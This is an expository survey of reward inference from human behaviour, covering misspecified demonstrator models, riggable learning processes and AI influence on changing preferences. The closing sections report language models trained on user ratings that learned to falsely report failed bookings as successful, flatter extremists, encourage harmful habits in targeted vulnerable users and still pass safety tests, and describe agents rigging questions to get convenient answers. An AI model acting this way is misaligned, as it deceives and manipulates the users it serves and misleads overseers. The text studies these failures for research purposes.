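An agent can also be wrong about whether the person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse. They call a person who just does the task "literal" and one who chooses informative actions "pedagogic". A literal agent uses ordinary IRL, while a pedagogic, or pragmatic, agent expects to be taught.

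In their example, a person crosses a park by the pavement or over the grass, and the agent has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person uses either route half the time, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose walking on the grass is allowed in 80% of parks. After seeing someone use the pavement, a literal agent, which assumes the person is literal, still thinks the grass is allowed with probability 0.4/0.6, or 67%, while a pedagogic agent is certain that it is forbidden. The table shows how often each agent guesses correctly.

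| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic agent | 100% | 60% |
| Literal agent | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds, possibly with ties, in every game where the person and the agent share a payoff. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the corresponding agents, and U the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

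The outer inequalities hold because each agent responds optimally to the person it expects. The middle one holds as long as a person who teaches a literal agent does at least as well as one who ignores it. So a pedagogic agent with a literal person never does better than a literal agent with a pedagogic person.

Which agent to build depends on how many people teach, as well as on the ranking. In the park, if a share q of people teach, the pedagogic agent is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4q. This is higher than the literal agent's 0.8 when more than half of people teach.

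Milli and Dragan then used the paths that 60 people took in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. The agent had to identify the true reward out of eight. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic agent with people who were just doing the task did significantly worse than the literal agent with people who were showing it. But with people who were showing the task, the literal agent also did slightly better than the pedagogic agent, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theory had predicted the opposite, and the pedagogic agent did do better when simulated teachers replaced the real ones.

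This may be partly because some people don't teach even when asked to. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30% were literal, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. The pedagogic agent was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways this mixture leaves out.

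A model that predicts people better would seem an obvious remedy. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted the teachers much better, yet it didn't improve the agent's guesses. They prove with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. To put their numbers in a kitchen, suppose someone wants tea three times and coffee six times:

- When they want tea, they fetch a teabag twice and boil water once.
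- When they want coffee, they boil water twice and fetch beans four times.

Two models both predict the tea-making correctly. For coffee, the accurate model expects beans two thirds of the time, and the rough model expects them one third of the time. The accurate model makes the whole record four times as likely. But beans always mean coffee, so predicting how often people fetch them doesn't help the agent infer the goal. Only boiling water is ambiguous. There the accurate model gives each drink a probability of 1/2, while the rough one gives coffee 2/3. If tea and coffee are equally likely at the start, the probability of getting all nine goals right is (1/2)³ = 0.125 with the accurate model and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 with the rough one. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison, but the data contain only two such cases.)

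### How much harm can a small error do?

Mistaking a beginner for an expert is a large error. Designers also want to know whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator is good enough, since they will never have a perfect one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under two assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is bounded in terms of the error in the human model. The assumptions are that a single reward fits the data best, and that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's, so halving the divergence halves the bound.

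For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either option. If all the probabilities stay between 20% and 80%, c is 0.16. Suppose the person's true preference for A is 1.10. The model predicts that they will choose A 75% of the time, but they actually choose it 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.0070, so the squared error is at most 0.0875 and the error is at most 0.30. The agent infers a preference of 1.39, an error of 0.29.

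The protection weakens when choices are nearly certain. If probabilities can reach 99%, c is at most 0.0099 and the multiplier is at least 202. A beginner who chooses at random when the model assigns 99% probability to one option produces a divergence of 1.61, and the bound is then too large to be useful.

Hong and colleagues also prove that, without the curvature condition, a small error in the model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, they can construct a demonstrator whose policy differs from the model only at the recorded actions. This demonstrator is almost indistinguishable from the model, but their true reward is far from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with simulated and human data, small model errors did not lead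 to large reward errors.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that only one reward fits. They ask when the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one, given unlimited data. An agent that assumes people are perfectly optimal loses this guarantee if they deviate from optimality at all. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model keeps it with anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A beginner doesn't meet this condition while the action they choose most often is not the best one. For the same reason, copying the most frequent suggestion can fail with a greedy learner.

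If the agent needs to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, the Boltzmann model tolerates only an error in β. None of the standard models tolerates even a small error in the discount rate or transition probabilities.

The park example shows how a tiny error in the discount rate can matter. The person's γ is 0.5, but the agent assumes 0.51. It correctly infers a reward of 1.10 for each step that ends in the park, plus some shaping that has no effect when γ is 0.51. This shaping could use Φ = −1,000 for the park and 0 for home. If the designers later correct γ to 0.5, the shaping no longer cancels, and each arrival in the park adds an extra 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10 to the reward. The agent will then keep the person at home. If it had kept using 0.51 in the same environment, it would have chosen correctly.

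*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can produce a distance of 0.5, which means the rewards are nearly unrelated. A small error in the observed policy can be just as harmful. For example, someone who prefers A by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference.

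Those are worst cases, and the scale contributes to them because it ignores how large the rewards are. It gives a mistake about someone who is almost indifferent the same weight as one about someone who cares a great deal. Skalse and Abate object in turn that Hong and colleagues' distance can be small for rewards with opposite rankings, and that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. They accept that limiting the possible rewards could soften their own results. For example, a rule against huge shaping terms would prevent the mistake in the park if the person's true reward obeyed it.

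The result about transition probabilities applies to beginners. A person who misjudges how a robot arm moves acts on the wrong transition probabilities, so an agent that assumes they understand the arm is wrong about which probabilities they are using. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative result to any model that computes the person's policy from the optimal action-values.

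### Can behaviour show which assumption is right?

Enough data can rule out a fixed policy. The sequence B, B, A, A, A, A is weak evidence of change, because a fixed demonstrator who makes six independent choices and picks B twice has a 1/15 chance of picking both Bs first. But if someone picks A in half of their first 300 choices and three quarters of the next 300, the difference is about 6.5 standard errors, which is too large for a fixed policy to be believable.

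The agent would still not know whether the person learned, got bored of B or reacted to something the agent did. It can test for the last of these by varying its actions at random, but this would miss expectations the person formed elsewhere.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the agent could not infer what a person wants even if it knew what the person would do in every situation. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's skills and biases and turns any reward into a policy. The agent knows the policy π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives.

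They construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. Two of them use R_π, which gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 otherwise. If the situation includes the history so far, the pairs for the person who chose B, B, A, A, A, A are:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes these six choices whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for B in rounds 1 and 2, and 1 for A in rounds 3 to 6 |
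| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for each of those same choices |

For every sensible explanation of the demonstrator's behavior with reward R, there is another explanation with reward −R and a planner that produces the same behavior from −R as the original planner does from R. Unlike shaping, negating the reward reverses the ranking of policies.

Even if the agent knows the type of demonstrator, it can't tell a reward from its opposite using the demonstrations alone. A fixed demonstrator who usually picks the better action behaves exactly like one with the opposite reward who usually picks the worse action. Similarly, a learner who appears to move towards what they enjoy could be moving towards what they dislike, and a teacher who appears to show the agent what they want could be a saboteur showing it what they would hate. The agent can rule out these possibilities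 only by assuming that people generally try to get what they want.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do, does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any pair that fits the policy gives a program for it, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. The policy can therefore be at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Turning a policy into a degenerate pair takes only a few extra instructions, so the degenerate pairs are also close to the minimum complexity. The mirror image of a sensible pair, which negates both the planner and the reward, is only slightly more complex than the sensible pair.

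If the shortest program for a policy represents a person's values and biases, a degenerate pair can contain that whole program and be only slightly longer, so the agent can't use simplicity to choose between the two. An agent that gave equal weight to R and −R would value every action at zero on average, and would have no reason to choose one over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person must separate this bias from their real valuation and explain why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The person's policy shows what they would pay in each case, but not which part of that price comes from the bias.

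All of this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short, but that language would have the answer built in. Counting running time as well as length doesn't restore the sensible pair's advantage either.

### What the agent has to be given

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One example would be that people usually prefer what they choose after practice. An agent that assumed this could treat the last four choices of A as better evidence of preference than the first two choices of B.

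Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and expect to because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win and believe from his confidence that he has an even stronger hand. Both explanations fit the call, but examining her reasoning would reveal which is right. An observer would still need to know which parts of that reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

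Researchers can also watch people do tasks whose rewards are already known. Ho and colleagues paid participants for points, so a detour over coloured tiles was evidence of teaching rather than a preference for orange. An agent could learn how someone plans from such tasks and use that to infer their rewards elsewhere. This would let it distinguish a reward from its negative, which can explain the same behaviour if the person is assumed to plan differently. But the method assumes that participants wanted the payment and that they plan the same way outside the experiment. Beginners may not, because they are still learning during the tasks used to study their planning.

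An agent could also learn people's biases from data instead of having researchers specify them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this by training a neural version of the demonstrator's planner. Learning the planner could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with one a network could learn lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

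## Can the agent steer the person it is learning from?

In an assistance game, the agent can learn about the reward parameter θ but can't change it. A real assistant may affect both the evidence it gets about a person's goals and the goals themselves. Suppose a music service can please pop fans more easily than jazz fans. It could ask for ratings mainly after pop songs, which would make its listeners look like pop fans. It could also play so much pop that they came to prefer it. Its estimate of their taste would be wrong in the first case, but may be right in the second because the service changed their taste.

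Here the agent can influence the person's preferences, and it gains when they are easy to satisfy. The adversary, by contrast, chose preferences to defeat the pair and make the agent fail.

### Asking for the convenient answer

Suppose an assistant has to provide dinner for someone who is equally likely to want a takeaway or a home-cooked meal. It earns 10 for bringing a takeaway to someone who wants one, but only 6 for cooking for someone who wants that, because it is not much of a cook. The wrong meal earns nothing. It can ask one of two questions first:

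- "Which would you prefer?" People answer this correctly 90% of the time.
- "Shall I just order something?" Whatever they want, 80% of people say yes.

Suppose the designers have programmed the agent to treat whatever the person answers as what the person wants. Its expected score is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 with the neutral question and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 with the leading question, so it asks the leading question. Judged by what people really want, the leading question earns 4.6 on average, compared with 7.2 for the neutral question.

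*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. It describes a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that the process gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. The dinner process is riggable because the neutral question leads on average to an equal mixture of the two rewards, while the leading question leads to an 80/20 mixture.

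A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned the banker reward, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has learned the doctor reward. The type of process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

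- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

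The coin-toss case is influenceable because no single probability for the banker reward works in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker reward, so its probability would have to be 1, but a child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor reward, so the banker reward's probability would have to be 0.

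### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward after every history. An agent would behave the same way under both.

The constructed rewards can be strange, though. For the coin-toss parents, if both would say "banker", the matching reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. The process then depends on a fixed fact, but nobody would recognize that fact as the child's proper career.

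An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the agent is still equally likely to want white or black to win. But after a swap it can get its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

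### Why Bayesian learning removes the incentive

An agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn about a fixed fact can't expect any question to move its belief in a chosen direction. In the dinner example, the agent first gives "takeaway" a probability of 50%. After the neutral question, that probability rises to 90% half the time and falls to 10% half the time, so the average is still 50%. After the leading question, it stays at 50% because the answer is unrelated to what the person wants. The agent would then order a takeaway and earn 5 on average. It would earn 7.2 on average by asking the neutral question, so it asks that one.

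The general proof starts from the fact that the average of P(μ | h) over everything that might happen is P(μ), whatever the agent does. If the reward depends only on μ, the average reward function can't depend on the agent's policy either. The agent can still choose its questions, but it gains only from answers that help it choose a better action.

This protection works only if the agent knows how each question affects the answer. Suppose the agent predicts from experience that 80% of people will say yes to the leading question, but updates its beliefs as if every answer were 90% reliable. If it asks the leading question, it can expect its belief in "takeaway" to rise to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. It therefore has an incentive to rig the answer again, even though it applies Bayes' rule to every answer.

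The model must also specify which fact the answers are about. If a first-time buyer of hiking boots would form different preferences after seeing different examples, the buyer may have no fixed preference for the agent to discover.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining one by a counterfactual. Suppose a person will write down the agent's goal in an hour. An agent that pursues whatever the note says has a reason to write it itself. An agent that pursues what the note would have said if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by doing so. In general, the designers choose a default policy π and define the right reward in each environment by what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed π:

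P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ), where the sum runs over complete histories.

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent has to estimate what would have happened under a policy it isn't following.

### What riggable agents do

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-3 grid, where the agent can visit either parent and then collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopts the first answer it receives, and gives each career a probability of one half if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent uses what the mother would say, and both agents' scores in the table are based on her answer.

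| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

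In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still makes the trip, because the banker reward becomes certain only when the agent hears her answer. Going straight to the money would be better under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to lose reward like this. Every riggable process can lead to such a choice if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

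In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids hearing that answer. It calculates that it earns 4.9, because it still gives the banker reward a probability of one half.

Making the learning process uninfluenceable conflicts with another common aim in AI safety, letting people correct a system's goals while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify this way will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires the designers to settle much more in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent.

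### When the agent's actions change the goals

Counterfactual learning gives the agent one fixed target, but a person's goals may change while the agent is serving them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a set Θ of reward parameters. The transition function

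T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next parameter together, so an action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's cognitive state. It includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate them.

In their main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially gives each step a value of 10 if the agent does nothing and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives a step a value of −100 if the agent does nothing and 100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. If the agent then does nothing, Bob goes back to his original views.

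Each version of Bob has a view about what the agent should do at every step, including steps at which he is the other version. The original Bob wants the agent never to show him conspiracy theories, while the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if, as here, no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Even if the agent has both reward functions exactly right, it may be unclear which one it should follow.

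A policy can be defined as influencing the person if it makes some ways θ could develop more or less likely than they would be if the agent did nothing. An objective then creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an agent. The table shows how they apply to Bob over ten steps, starting from his original views, and to Derek, an example adapted from one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if the agent persuades him to become one, he will dislike it.

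| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the agent | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the agent may not change how it develops | Do nothing | Do nothing |
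| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under real-time reward, doing nothing earns 10 on each of the ten steps, for a total of 100. Showing Bob conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. With only two steps, influencing Bob would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20, so the agent has an incentive to influence him only if there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user thinks at that moment.

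Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, the first version of a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the second values them at 25 and 20. Influence moves the person to the second version, and inaction moves them back. Both versions prefer inaction. Starting from the first version, ten steps of inaction earn 50, but nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

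Final reward gives the agent even more reason to influence Bob, since his original self's objections don't count at all. The agent would influence him even with only one step available, because its reward would be 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to standard RLHF, where people judge a language model's answer after reading it. A model can do well by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the reader or hiding information.

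The initial-reward objective protects Bob if the agent learns his goals before he has changed. If it learns them when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back in if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his goals again later may not help, because by then Bob will say he wants to stay as he is. In Derek's case, by contrast, satisfying his initial ambition turns him into someone who dislikes the result, and by his new standards he loses 10 per step.

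The natural shifts reward lets goals develop as they would have without the agent. Without the agent, Derek would have kept his ambition, so under this reward the agent still pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective rules this out, but it also prevents the agent from helping anyone change for the better.

Myopic reward does not reliably prevent influence either. A myopic recommender can favor clickbait because it gets more clicks today, even though it makes users trust the recommendations less later. YouTube considered planning further ahead partly to avoid this, but a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a permanent change in the person would raise the average long-run reward, a real-time agent will cause that change once its horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers cases with two reward functions and no randomness.

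A system may also optimize over a longer horizon than its designers realize. Suppose a recommender always picks the video predicted to lead to the most viewing time over the whole session, and the company keeps retraining the prediction model on the latest sessions. Each choice is greedy, but Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle brings the recommender's policy closer and closer to the one a long-horizon planner would choose.

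Privileging one reward works only if the designers choose the right one, such as what the person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Even a good choice may not stop the agent from influencing the person away from that reward. For example, an agent that privileges Derek's ambition turns him into someone who no longer has it.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. From the allowed policies, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the agent may encourage either career. The agent must do nothing with Bob, because showing him one conspiracy theory in ten steps would lower his original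 self's total from 100 to −10.

This caution can also rule out influence that many people might accept. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had more energy. ParetoUD doesn't nudge her. Many people would want the agent to leave Bob alone but might accept a nudge for Diana. However, the two examples have exactly the same numbers, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike.

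### Objections and alternatives

Carroll and colleagues agree that making θ part of the state can turn the DR-MDP into an ordinary decision problem once someone has chosen an objective. But the larger state doesn't determine whether today's action should be judged by Bob's preferences today or by his preferences tomorrow. Using the current θ at each step is the same as choosing the real-time reward objective.

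One could defend real-time reward by arguing that if Bob really gains 800 by becoming a conspiracy theorist, the agent should help him become one. This assumes that the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale and can be added up over time, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. If the original Bob hated the prospect enough, he could raise his objection from 100 to more than 800, and a ten-step agent would leave him alone. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and the two could go on exaggerating forever.

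Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one true reward behind all these changes for the agent to find. They also argue that no available method could recover it, partly because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. A full DR-MDP would also be hard to learn, since the agent would need to know every reward function the person might come to have and how its own actions would lead to each one.

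A weakness in Carroll and colleagues' framework is that Influence and ParetoUD both depend on a baseline of what would happen if the agent did nothing. A recommender has to show something, and it is unclear which list of videos counts as inaction. The framework also cannot directly represent a wish about change itself, such as Diana's wish to become someone who enjoys exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one θ to another. They are cautiously hopeful, because people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

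More recent work proposes changing the aim of alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that testing only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish one that respects a person's agency from one that shapes what they want. It therefore treats how preferences form and change as part of the alignment problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a similar argument by Kanwal and Tran (2026), who want research to focus on how values form over the long term. It extends the question to whole populations, studying how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between people. Both proposals widen what designers should monitor, but designers still have to decide which changes are acceptable, as they do for Bob and Diana.

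### Training on feedback from users

Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on ratings from users, which are free and reflect how satisfied customers are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model to produce more of what users liked, and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation:

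- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users who asked for a booking couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that it had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to try it and then give better ratings.
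- Users with political views asked about politics. The model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme of them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone. The false booking is a clear case of convenient evidence, since the user still wants a ticket and gives a good rating only because they don't know they haven't got one. The advice about smoking is closer to a DR-MDP, since the model changes what the user does, which changes how they judge the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic. Their simulated users had a good experience after the harmful choice, while many real harms take longer to appear.

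In a second, more realistic version of the therapy test, only some users rewarded bad advice, and the others gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. This could easily go unnoticed in an average over all conversations. However, the model could identify the vulnerable users fairly easily, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

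Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

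These experiments date from 2024 and used a model far weaker than the models of 2026. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the cause is the imperfect feedback. Real people might not respond as the simulated users did. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, cites evidence that language models can reproduce aspects of human thinking, and suggests that results from simulations could therefore carry over to people. But a simulated user could match people in many ways and still be easier to manipulate.

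*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether real users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. The researchers combined it with a model of helpfulness, based on experts' comparisons, and another that penalized harmful replies. The Love model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request.

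This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that real feedback can favour a reply the user shouldn't get. The separate safety model could counteract the bias where it detects the harm. But a Love reaction shows only that someone liked a reply, not whether earlier replies changed what they like. To detect such changes, researchers would need to track users' preferences over time and compare them with those of similar people who hadn't used the chatbot, since tastes also change without it.
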